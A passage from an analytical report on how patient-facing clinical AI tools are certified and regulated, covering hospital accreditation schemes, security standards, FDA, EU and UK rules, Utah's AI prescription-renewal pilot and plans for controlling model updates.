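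Hospitals also decide for themselves how risky each tool is. The guidance advises them to check tools that inform clinical decisions more often than tools that help with administration. This is sensible, but hospitals could underestimate the risk of voice agents, because the guidance lists patient communication as a support service, alongside scheduling and documentation. A hospital might rate an agent that makes reminder calls as low-risk, even though a patient on one of those calls may mention chest pain. The guidance does tell hospitals to ask what could go wrong if a tool performs poorly, and a hospital that considered this carefully would rate the agent as higher-risk.

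Joel Klein, the chief digital and information officer at Hackensack Meridian Health, described the assessment in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The assessor uses "tracers", a method from ordinary hospital inspections. She picks a tool from the hospital's inventory and asks for everything related to it, including the vendor's contract, the data the hospital used to evaluate it and the hospital's risk rating. She then asks the staff who use the tool whether they follow its advice, ignore it or don't know the tool exists. One emergency nurse said she treated the output as another data point, like a white blood cell count.

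Tracing is much better than reading policies alone, because the assessor can find out whether anybody follows them, but it covers few tools. Suppose a hospital has 100 AI tools and skipped its own checks on ten of them. An assessor who traces one tool at random has a 10% chance of picking one of the ten. At Hackensack Meridian, the assessor chose a long, heavily negotiated contract with a major corporate partner. Klein thought this was a good choice because it showed how the system handles complicated deals. Picking the tools that could do the most harm would be better for patients' safety.

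Healthcare Dive reports that Hackensack Meridian completed the process in three weeks, though its internal framework had been running for four years. Applicants pay a fee based on their type and size. Neither the launch coverage nor Hackensack Meridian's announcement gives the price or an expiry date. Hackensack Meridian, which has 18 hospitals, appears to be the only publicly named recipient. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, says many of its member health systems are preparing to apply.

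The Joint Commission doesn't certify products or, as Hooper Lundy & Bookman point out, "appropriate use cases". So even if a hospital's general process is excellent, its certificate doesn't mean the Commission has judged language models suitable for phoning patients after surgery.

### URAC's track for developers

URAC, a non-profit accreditor founded in 1990, launched its healthcare AI accreditation in 2025, with one set of standards for organisations that use AI and another for those that build it. Griffin (2026) lists the standards in *URAC Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare (AIHC) Accreditation*. Both groups must meet requirements on privacy, contracts, staff and risk analysis. Organisations that use AI must also test and monitor tools in their own setting and check that the tools suit their patients. Developers must have procedures for testing before release, for validation, and for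 dealing with false findings and "drift", a gradual change in performance. They must also tell customers about the system's intended use, testing and limitations.

These are good topics for a developer's standard, but the reviewers mostly check documents. URAC's *We are here to guide you every step of the way* describes the process for all its programmes. The applicant uploads evidence for each requirement, and for most requirements a single document with proper citations is enough at this stage. If something is missing, the reviewer explains what to add. The reviewer then meets staff and looks through files, in person or online, to check whether daily practice matches the policies. Finally, a committee decides from a report that doesn't name the applicant.

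URAC's reviewers check that the developer has a testing procedure and follows it. The published process does not include a step where they question the model as a patient would, although they are nurses and pharmacists and could probably recognise dangerous advice if they read it.

The same reviewer helps the applicant improve its submission, scores it and carries out the later review. URAC regards this help as education, and it probably does leave organisations with better policies. Working together for months may also make the reviewer reluctant to fail the applicant. Hiding the applicant's name from the committee prevents favouritism towards famous companies, but the committee still depends on the reviewer's report.

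According to URAC's *Everything you need to know to help with your accreditation process*, a review usually takes four to five months and accreditation lasts three years. Applicants pay according to their size and number of sites, and get no refund if they fail. This gives URAC less reason to pass a weak applicant, although a company that fails is unlikely to return for another programme. URAC also checks some organisations at random during the three years, after giving them notice.

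Language models can change a lot in three years. Hippocratic AI went from Polaris 1.0 to Polaris 5.0 in less time than that. URAC requires accredited organisations to report material changes within 30 days. Its examples include a new owner, a new address and a government investigation, but not a new model. A developer could reasonably conclude that replacing the model doesn't count as a material change.

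URAC announced its first three AI accreditations in August 2026. Guidehealth, whose tools support care-management nurses and communication with patients, qualified as both a developer and a user. RediMinds, which uses AI in settling payment disputes, also qualified as both, and SandsRx, a specialty pharmacy, qualified as a user (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*). The review led RediMinds to write a formal policy on "shadow AI", meaning tools that employees use without approval, and to restrict what employees can type into public chatbots, which are benefits that testing a model would not have produced.

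URAC markets its accreditation as much more than this. On *Health Care AI*, a page for developers, URAC invites them to present their product as "the gold standard for safety, equity, and compliance in health care". Further down, URAC states that accreditation does not certify an AI system's safety or effectiveness. The disclaimer is accurate, so a developer that followed the marketing advice would mislead its customers.

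Shawn Griffin, URAC's chief executive, says that "nobody can buy our accreditation" and that an independent audit can show a tool is trustworthy, according to Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI*. The first claim is probably right, but the second is hard to reconcile with the disclaimer, unless "trustworthy" means only that the developer is well organised.

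### The laboratories that would have tested models

CHAI once planned to test the models themselves. In late 2023, its leaders proposed a national network of assurance laboratories to check whether health AI was fair, valid, effective and safe. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs* describes the plan as it stood in 2024, when Anderson expected about 30 laboratories within the year and promised to publish their report cards in a public registry. Those report cards would have been far more useful to a patient than a certificate for the hospital.

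The report cards were to be "model cards", which CHAI compares to nutrition labels. Under the draft, the card would list a tool's intended uses, target patients, maintenance requirements, and known risks and biases, according to Healthcare Dive. CHAI (2024) expected to finish the card and its process for certifying laboratories by the end of April 2025. Anderson called the card "a minimum threshold around disclosure and transparency" in Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI floats draft framework to certify AI assurance labs*.

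Startups and their investors objected almost immediately. In March, Reader (2024) reported that they had been left out of the planning, while CHAI's members included Google, Microsoft, Johns Hopkins and the Mayo Clinic. They feared that large companies would control which products reached the market. With the laboratories housed in academic medical centres, a startup might also have to show its technology to an institution that was building a rival product.

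CHAI's own members were also unsure how the laboratories would work. In October 2024 about 80 people met to discuss who the main customers would be, how the laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest and who would pay, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs*. If developers pay, a laboratory has a reason to please them. If hospitals pay, the poorest ones may go without results, unless they can read those that richer hospitals bought. Public money would avoid both problems but would require political support.

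CHAI lost that support. The two federal health officials who sat on its board as non-voting members left in July 2024, after Republican lawmakers criticised the arrangement. In October 2025 the deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, and the head of the FDA, Marty Makary, accused CHAI of acting as a "quasi-regulatory" body and refused to spend taxpayers' money on assurance laboratories. Microsoft and Amazon then left the group.

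CHAI had dropped the plan by then. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* dates the decision to early 2025, months before CHAI announced any change. Anderson now calls the laboratories a misstep and says clinicians were more interested in monitoring a tool after installation than in testing it before purchase. Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* says CHAI had certified two laboratories, but the national network never opened.

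I don't think hospitals' need for help with monitoring makes independent testing less important. When 50 hospitals consider the same voice agent, it is wasteful for each to test it from scratch, and most can't afford to test it properly. One laboratory could make 10,000 test calls and share the results with all 50.

The idea continues on a smaller scale. CHAI's partner BeeKeeper AI runs vendors' heart failure algorithms on patient data from two medical schools, in a secure system that should ease the worry about trade secrets. The American Heart Association is working on a similar laboratory for predictive tools in heart disease. Neither would be enough to test a patient-facing language model, because old records don't contain replies to the questions the model generates. A laboratory for these models would also need people to play the patients.

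The model card also remains, and the Joint Commission and CHAI recommend that hospitals use it to collect information from vendors. Others can check a nutrition label by testing the food, but without the laboratories, a hospital may have only the vendor's word that a model card is accurate.

### ISO/IEC 42001, HITRUST and SOC 2

Vendors also cite general standards, which cover many industries or deal mainly with data security. Net Health (2026), which sells software to healthcare providers, announced in June that it had been certified to ISO/IEC 42001, which it called "the International Standard for Responsible AI Management". Vendors pay for certification to any of the three common standards, and the price depends mostly on the vendor's size and how much of its business the audit covers.

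| Standard | What an outsider examines | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the company manages AI: policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and improvement | Usually three years, with yearly audits |
| HITRUST | Whether the company has the required security and privacy controls | One or two years, depending on the level |
| SOC 2 | Whether the company's controls meet criteria for security and, optionally, privacy and other matters | A report on one date or a past period, which customers usually expect the company to renew each year |

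ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest to covering clinical safety. A certified company must assess how its AI could harm people and must have a process for checking that its systems work. But the standard applies to any organisation that develops or uses AI, including banks and warehouses, so it contains no clinical questions and sets no required accuracy. A company might decide that its agent should recognise 95% of emergencies, test the agent against that target and keep careful records. A hospital couldn't learn from the certificate that the target was 95%, or whether 95% is good enough.

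HITRUST certifies that a company protects information. It also offers an assessment of AI security, which covers threats such as someone tampering with a model. Security has some bearing on clinical safety, since an attacker who changed a model's instructions could make it give dangerous advice, but a secure model can still tell a patient to take the wrong dose.

One of SOC 2's optional categories, "processing integrity", includes accuracy, which here means that the system processes data as the company intended. If a patient reports a fever and the system stores the right temperature, sends it to the right model and delivers the model's reply unchanged, the processing may be accurate even if the reply is medically wrong. SOC 2 results in an accounting firm's report, not a certificate. The report can list failures, so a hospital should read it instead of just asking whether the vendor has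 one.

Hospitals are right to want these documents. People tell voice agents about their medicines, pregnancies and drinking, and a leak of those calls could do serious harm.

### A certified hospital buys a voice agent

Suppose a hospital with the Joint Commission's certificate buys an agent that phones patients after knee replacements. On the fourth day, a man tells it his wound is weeping and asks whether this can wait until his appointment next week. The hospital's website displays the certificate, so he assumes somebody has checked the agent's answers.

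| What he might want to know | What the certificate tells him |
|---|---|
| Is anyone at the hospital responsible for the agent? | Almost certainly, since the assessor looked at how the hospital oversees AI |
| What may the vendor do with a recording of his call? | The contract should limit this, but he can't tell what the limits are |
| Did the hospital ask how the vendor tested the agent? | It should have, but he can't tell what the vendor answered |
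| Will anyone notice if an update makes the agent worse? | The hospital should have a way to check, but he can't tell how often it does so |
| How often does the agent give wrong advice about wounds? | Nothing |
| How often does it fail to recognise an emergency? | Nothing |
| Is it safer than the nurse who used to call? | Nothing |

In this example the hospital bought the agent after earning the certificate, so the assessor can't have looked at the agent. Even if it had been in the inventory, she might have traced a different tool. The certificate is evidence about the hospital's habits, and good habits make it somewhat more likely that the hospital turned down a worse agent and would switch this one off if it became dangerous.

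An announcement like Hackensack Meridian Health's could easily mislead the man. In it, the health system tells patients that it evaluates and monitors its AI tools for safety and performance, and that the award recognises its "responsible, safe, and ethical adoption" of AI. It doesn't mention that the Joint Commission does not certify the tools. It also invites patients to ask their care team how AI may support their care, which is good advice, but the team may not know much about the agent. Healthcare Dive cites a survey in which only 27% of clinicians said they knew how their organisation was handling AI governance.

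### Are these schemes worth having?

I think certification schemes are worthwhile, mainly because many hospitals would do less without them. A small rural hospital may have no one whose job includes AI, and following a list of basic duties is much easier than writing one. Joint Commission leaders say in *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026) that they designed the standards for small rural clinics as well as major health systems. Griffin says URAC doesn't expect a community clinic to have the same procedures as a large academic hospital, but it does expect a workable plan for choosing tools and monitoring them.

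The duty to monitor also matters because many clinical language models reach patients without a regulator's authorisation. Even an authorised tool may work worse in some hospitals, for instance where more patients have accents that cause speech recognition errors. The hospital is often the only organisation that could discover this. Griffin points out that an accreditor can also revise its standards faster than a government can usually change the law.

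The flexibility that helps small hospitals is also a weakness, because a hospital can meet a requirement to have a plan with a poor one. Monitoring is also expensive. Anderson says one of the country's best-resourced hospitals was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. A rural hospital can't afford anything close to that, so it may do very little monitoring even if its policy mentions it.

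Certification schemes also have conflicts of interest, because applicants pay the accreditors and companies that sell AI help write the rules. URAC's advisory committee included people from Aidoc, which sells AI for reading medical scans, and Verily, Alphabet's health company, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Why URAC Sees Urgency in Creating an AI Accreditation in Healthcare* (2025). CHAI receives money from health systems and shares revenue with some startups. Experts who know the technology often work for companies that sell it, so excluding them all would produce worse standards. But the arrangement makes the standards less likely to include a test that many of those companies' products would fail.

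There is no evidence yet on whether certification reduces harm, since the first hospital system received its certificate only in July. I suspect hospitals will benefit modestly, but patients and buyers who mistake the certificate for a test of the product will lose some of the benefit by checking less themselves.

The Joint Commission could reduce that confusion cheaply by requiring certified hospitals to publish a few facts about every patient-facing tool: which version is in use, how many conversations clinicians have reviewed, how many emergencies it missed and when it was last checked. Journalists, researchers and other hospitals would read them, though the man with the weeping wound probably wouldn't.

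Publishing the numbers would also help measure rare errors, which no small hospital can do alone. If clinicians at one hospital review 2,000 calls and find no severe errors, the true rate could still be as high as one in 667, by the rule of three. If 50 hospitals using the same version each get the same result, the upper limit falls to about one in 33,000. The 2025 guidance encourages hospitals to report AI safety incidents confidentially to an independent body. This is a good start, but to calculate an error rate, hospitals would also have to report how many calls they reviewed and which version of the model made them.

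## What do regulators and medical boards require?

Certificates are voluntary, but a company needs a regulator's legal permission, called marketing authorisation, to sell all but the simplest medical devices. Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. Whether software counts as a device therefore depends on its maker's claims as well as what it can do, and many clinical language models reach patients without review by any regulator.

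### The American exemption for doctors' tools

In 2016 the US Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from tests and sensors.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a published guideline.
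3. It supports a healthcare professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she needn't rely mainly on the software.

The third criterion rules out software that advises patients, which the FDA generally treats as a device, according to the training provider CITI Program. The fourth is awkward for language models. A model can cite the guideline behind its advice for a doctor to look up, but the reasons it gives aren't necessarily what produced its answer, and a busy doctor may not check them.

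The FDA loosened its reading of these criteria on 6 January 2026. Its 2022 guidance had drawn complaints that it added conditions Congress never wrote, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, from the consultancy Hardian Health, notes that the new version more clearly allows software to give a single recommendation instead of a list of options. In Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute describes two radiology uses on which he thinks the agency has reversed its position.

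On the same day, the FDA revised its guidance on "general wellness" products, which it mostly does not regulate if they are low-risk and promote a healthy lifestyle. A chatbot that suggests a bedtime routine would normally qualify, but one that tells people whether their chest pain needs urgent care would not. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the two documents would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that neither document specifically mentions AI, and that the agency unusually made the changes without asking for public comment.

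### What a disclaimer can do

Whether a chatbot is regulated as a medical device can depend on how the company selling it describes it. A company that advertises that its chatbot can tell whether chest pain is an emergency is selling a medical device. Another company that sells the same chatbot as a wellness companion and states that it doesn't diagnose may avoid review, although its customers can type in the same symptoms and get the same answer.

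The law considers the maker's intention because almost anything can have a medical use. Without that test, the FDA would have to review search engines and encyclopaedias. But the test also gives companies a reason to keep their claims vague. It may discourage them from publishing studies of how well a general chatbot diagnoses illness, since a regulator could treat such a study as evidence of the product's intended use.

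A disclaimer doesn't always exempt software from FDA oversight. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* explains that even lower-risk software can come under oversight if its labelling, claims or functions suggest clinical decision-making or time-critical use. Doctronic is a difficult case because the company promises a diagnosis and treatment plan in minutes on its website but denies that it practises medicine.

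Hippocratic AI's "non-diagnostic" label is easier to defend because its agents mostly do administrative jobs. But when an agent decides whether a patient with a swollen calf needs a nurse, a regulator could treat the decision either as a safety feature of an administrative tool or as triage, which is a medical purpose.

### What the FDA asks for

How much evidence a device needs depends on its risk and on whether a similar device already exists. There are three main routes:

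- Clearance, also called 510(k): the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Laboratory tests or past patient data are often enough.
- De Novo classification: the device is new but carries low or moderate risk, so the maker must show that general rules and some special ones can keep it safe.
- Premarket approval: the device carries high risk, and the maker usually needs clinical trials.

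UpDoc's insulin app, the first cleared device to use a patient-facing language model, took the first route. A fixed algorithm works out the dose, so comparing the app with existing dose calculators makes sense for that part. The comparison is less helpful for the conversation, because the app could misunderstand a patient who says she skipped breakfast, an error a calculator can't make. Evidence about the dose calculation wouldn't show how often the app gets the inputs wrong.

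The FDA had not authorised any device based on generative AI when its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, first discussed the subject in November 2024. Members stressed monitoring after release, because a device can perform differently from one hospital to the next and may change over time. A year later the committee considered mental health chatbots, starting with a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression. Members thought it might help people who can't get a therapist, but worried that it would miss suicidal thoughts. They were warier of versions for children and versions sold without a prescription. The committee only advises the FDA, so its views don't bind developers.

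The FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices on 7 January 2026, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). Companies planning a study of a language model now have less official guidance on clinical evidence than they did in 2025, although the legal standards for authorisation remain.

### CE marking in Europe

In the European Union, a CE mark on a medical device is the manufacturer's declaration that the device meets the Medical Device Regulation. For the lowest-risk devices, class I, the manufacturer usually makes the declaration alone. For classes IIa, IIb and III, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national government has authorised to check devices.

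Rule 11 of the regulation puts software in class IIa or higher if clinicians or patients use its output to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Read literally, the rule would put almost any tool that gives advice about chest pain in class III, but under EU guidance, the class also depends on how strongly the output determines what happens next, so a tool that informs a doctor can be in a lower class than one that makes the decision.

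Prof. Valmed, a German product built on a language model, received a class IIb certificate in 2025. It answers healthcare professionals' questions by searching a library of checked medical documents, and it isn't for patients. To get a certificate in this class, a manufacturer has to give the notified body a clinical evaluation. EU guidance divides the evaluation of medical software into three questions:

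- Does medical research support a link between the software's output and the patient's condition?
- Does the software reliably produce the correct output from the information it gets?
- Does the output give clinically useful results for the intended users and patients?

This review goes well beyond ISO/IEC 42001 or a hospital's certificate because the reviewers have to consider whether the product itself works. But the regulation generally requires clinical investigations only for implants and class III devices, so manufacturers of other devices can often rely on published research and tests on past cases. A public summary of safety and clinical performance is also required only for implants and class III devices. A doctor who wants to know Prof. Valmed's error rate therefore can't count on finding it in an official document.

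The EU's AI Act will add requirements for high-risk AI on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. AI counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs a notified body's certificate. The Act also lists some high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage. A 2026 amendment postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. In the meantime, manufacturers still have to comply with the Medical Device Regulation.

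### Britain's AI Airlock

Great Britain accepts CE-marked devices. Its own older rules put a lot of medical software in class I, where manufacturers certify their own products. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) plans to tighten these rules. To learn what evidence to require, it opened the AI Airlock in 2024, a programme in which companies and regulators test AI devices together.

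Two products in the first group used language models to write text for clinicians. Philips's tool drafts the concluding section of a radiology report, and AutoMedica's answers clinicians' questions from national guidelines. Both carry a risk of hallucination. Other work in the pilot dealt with explaining a model's output and detecting a decline in its performance after installation. A second group of seven technologies followed in 2025, including AI for clinical note-taking.

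The Airlock is useful because it lets the regulator see how these products fail before it writes rules for them. The companies also learn what the regulator will expect, which could give them a head start over competitors that weren't chosen. A place in the Airlock doesn't give a company permission to sell its product or certify that the product is safe.

### Utah's trial of prescription renewals

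Device regulators assess whether a product works. Utah is also testing whether software can do work that the law reserves for licensed clinicians. A 2024 law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend certain state rules for a company while it tests a product. The company Doctronic signed an agreement under this law in October 2025 and launched its prescription service in January 2026.

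A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or label. The system checks a national prescription database for a more recent prescription, asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness, and then renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. It can renew for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The roughly 190 drugs it can renew include antidepressants, contraceptives and medicines that prevent blood clots, such as apixaban and clopidogrel, but not injections.

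The company's proposal, which forms part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), reduces human review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy gets the prescription |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
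| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two differently, with the company checking only 10% of cases. The state should clarify which account is correct, because a 10% sample would miss most of the errors that a full review could find.

Utah's AI prescribing pilot was still in phase one after seven months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They thought the system was overcautious in 31% of the cases it passed to a doctor.

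A second doctor then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This procedure could only raise the approval rate, because no second doctor reviewed the 91% that the first had accepted. If a second doctor had questioned 9% of those too, both doctors would have approved only about 83% of the renewals.

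Some disagreement is normal, and the State of Utah told its medical board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. But these reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they were reviewing a recommendation the AI had already made. They also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss something it had not asked about. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to require access to patients' existing health records. The state has since listed better record access among its improvements to the pilot, along with removing one drug and starting an independent evaluation.

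The state's other safety evidence is fairly reassuring for ordinary users. In an early update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that none of the reported disagreements between the system and its doctors rated above "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers found weaknesses when they tried to misuse the system, but the office thinks its safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely.

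Even perfect results in the first two phases would leave a lot of uncertainty. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, by the rule of three. If they found none among all 1,250 patients, it could still be about one in 400. In phase three, if one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, 10,000 renewals would include about ten dangerous ones. Doctors who reviewed 5–10% of the renewals would, on average, see no more than one of those ten.

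A fair judgement also requires a comparison with current practice. Doctronic argues in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without talking to the patient. If so, a system that asks eight sets of questions might catch problems that a hurried doctor misses. Delays are also dangerous, since a patient who runs out of apixaban could have a stroke. The pilot can't settle the comparison without error rates for ordinary renewals and outcomes for patients who used each service.

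### The medical board's objections

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the agreement only after the state had signed it. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that a renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient. The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the board's role is advisory.

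The state's answer works for phase one, when the AI does little more than prepare a case for a doctor. It doesn't address the medical board's objection to the later phases, when patients will get their medicines before any doctor has reviewed their case. The state has since set up a joint working group with the medical board, which it could have done before the launch. According to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), the five-member board that oversees the programme consists of AI specialists and has no doctors.

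Among other critics, the American College of Physicians (2026) asked for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Public Citizen, a consumer group, has asked whether such systems amount to practising medicine without a licence.

Accountability is another weak point. The agreement protects doctors from discipline by the state's licensing division if their only role in an AI renewal was to be the named prescriber. The AI has no licence either, so if a renewal harms a patient, there may be no licence at stake, although the state can cancel the pilot and the patient can sue. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility for such injuries, according to TechTarget. The state says the company has since clarified its terms on liability.

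Utah can waive only its own rules, so federal law still applies. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah law limits an agreement to 12 months, with one 12-month extension (Utah Code, *Program extension*, 2026). Doctronic would then need the legislature to change the law to continue the experiment in its present form.

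### Should a model have a licence?

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah is already "giving something that is not human a medical license", whatever the state calls it. He doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but wants AI to meet rigorous standards like those for doctors.

The comparison is useful because new doctors work under supervision and take on more as they improve, and Utah's three phases follow a similar pattern. A device authorisation, by contrast, covers a product with a stated purpose, so it suits an insulin app better than a system that may discuss anything a patient brings up. The State of Utah's slide set *AI in Clinical Medicine* acknowledges that no regulatory category exists for software that behaves like a supervised or semi-autonomous practitioner.

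But a model differs from a doctor in ways that matter for licensing. An update can make a model worse overnight, whereas a good doctor who moves to a new town keeps roughly the same abilities. A recurring error in a model affects everyone who uses it, not just one doctor's patients. Discipline could also work better for a model, since suspending it would stop every copy at once. And a regulator could give a model a much narrower licence than a doctor's, for instance one that only allows it to renew prescriptions for blood pressure tablets.

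Doctors' organisations mostly reject the word "licence" for AI but accept some of the idea. The American Medical Association (AMA) has adopted a policy that AI can't hold a physician's licence, which it explains in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*. Washington State's medical commission is drafting a similar policy, according to the Brad Sherman Regulatory Conference slides *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026). In October the AMA also published a framework for AI agents that requires evidence before AI is given clinical authority, according to Bruce's *AMA* (2026) in Becker's Hospital Review. These positions are compatible because a state can require evidence that software is competent and still hold a person or company legally responsible for it.

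The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the boards that license and discipline American doctors, took a similar position in December 2026. It recommended physician-level standards for autonomous clinical AI, with tighter oversight and accountability for tools that diagnose conditions or renew prescriptions (Landi, 2026). The recommendations follow from a workgroup it set up to study AI working with little or no supervision. The workgroup's remit included patient assessment, informed consent, documentation and the standard of care that AI tools should meet (FSMB, 2026).

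This is a change from the federation's 2024 position, which put the responsibility on the doctor. JD Supra explains that under that policy, a physician who failed to apply human judgement to an AI's output breached a professional duty. That rule is clear when a doctor uses the AI, but it can't protect a patient if no doctor has read the prescription.

The new recommendations have no force until states adopt them, and some boards couldn't enforce them even then. State law usually lets boards discipline licensed people, not software companies. Utah's board couldn't stop a pilot that most of its members opposed. To enforce the recommendations, legislatures would have to give boards new powers or give the job to another agency. Legislatures may instead follow Utah, since a national coalition is preparing bills for similar test programmes in 2027.

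Some states have addressed the simpler problem of chatbots that pass themselves off as licensed professionals. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, applies the state's rules on professional titles to AI. A company's advertising and products can't use words or letters that imply a licensed human is giving the advice. WellSpan's agent could probably introduce itself to a Californian as Ana, but not as Nurse Ana. Oregon has also barred AI from using nurses' titles.

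These laws are worth having because patients may trust a nurse's advice more than a program's. They are also easy to enforce, since an official needs only to read the advertisement or talk to the chatbot. But they don't require the advice to be good, so an agent that correctly says it is AI can miss a stroke without breaking them.

### When the model changes

Any evidence that regulators or medical boards require about a language model may soon be out of date. A company may replace the tested version within months, and the old results may not apply to the new one. Some developers can't prevent such changes, because they rent their main model from another company, which may alter or withdraw it.

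Regulators traditionally ask for a new review when a change could significantly affect a device's safety. Reviewing every model update would be slow and might keep patients on an older, worse model, but ignoring updates would make the original review almost meaningless after a year or two.

The main answer is a predetermined change control plan, which the regulator reviews along with the original device. Congress gave the FDA explicit power to accept such plans in 2022, and the agency published final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024. If a later change follows the plan, the company can make it without a new application. Suppose a company wants authorisation for an agent that phones patients after knee replacements, and expects to replace its language model twice a year. Its plan would have three parts:

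1. A description of the changes. The company may replace the language model, but the agent will still only check on recovery and escalate problems.
2. A protocol for testing them. Each new model must handle 2,000 emergency calls and 2,000 routine ones, for example, and the company can't release it if it misses more emergencies than a limit set in advance.
3. An assessment of their effects. The company explains what could go wrong, such as the new model understanding some accents less well, and how the tests would reveal it.

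The company would need a new review before letting the agent adjust painkiller doses, because the authorised use does not cover that.

This works well for changes that a company can predict. The company has to choose its pass mark before it knows how the new model will do, which makes it harder to explain away a bad result. But the tests can find only the kinds of failure they cover. A company that uses the same 4,000 calls for every update may also end up tuning its models to those calls, so the protocol should require calls that the developers haven't seen.

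American, Canadian and British regulators agreed on common principles for these plans in 2023. Under the EU's AI Act, a change that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment doesn't count as a substantial modification, so it doesn't require a new assessment. But the developer of a general chatbot that no regulator has classed as a device can still change how it answers questions about chest pain without telling anyone.

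Utah's agreement with Doctronic only partly covers model updates. Doctronic needs written approval to amend its proposal, but in that proposal it already promises regular updates and the use of clinical outcomes in training. The three phases are based on numbers of patients rather than model versions. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's chief executives, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals now that doctors have found some of its escalations overcautious.

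That may well be sensible, since needless escalations delay treatment. But the doctors' 91% agreement was measured on the cautious system, and a more permissive one will approve some of the harder cases that used to go to a doctor. Mello warns of this kind of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes that get less scrutiny than the original product did.

The effect of such a change is hard to measure with a small sample. If tuning doubled the rate of inappropriate renewals from 1% to 2%, doctors would need to review about 2,300 renewals from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than the first two phases would provide if each patient renewed one prescription. The state could reduce the number of reviews needed by having doctors check only the cases where the two versions disagree. It could also require Doctronic to return to phase one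 for those cases whenever the company changes the model or makes the system less cautious.
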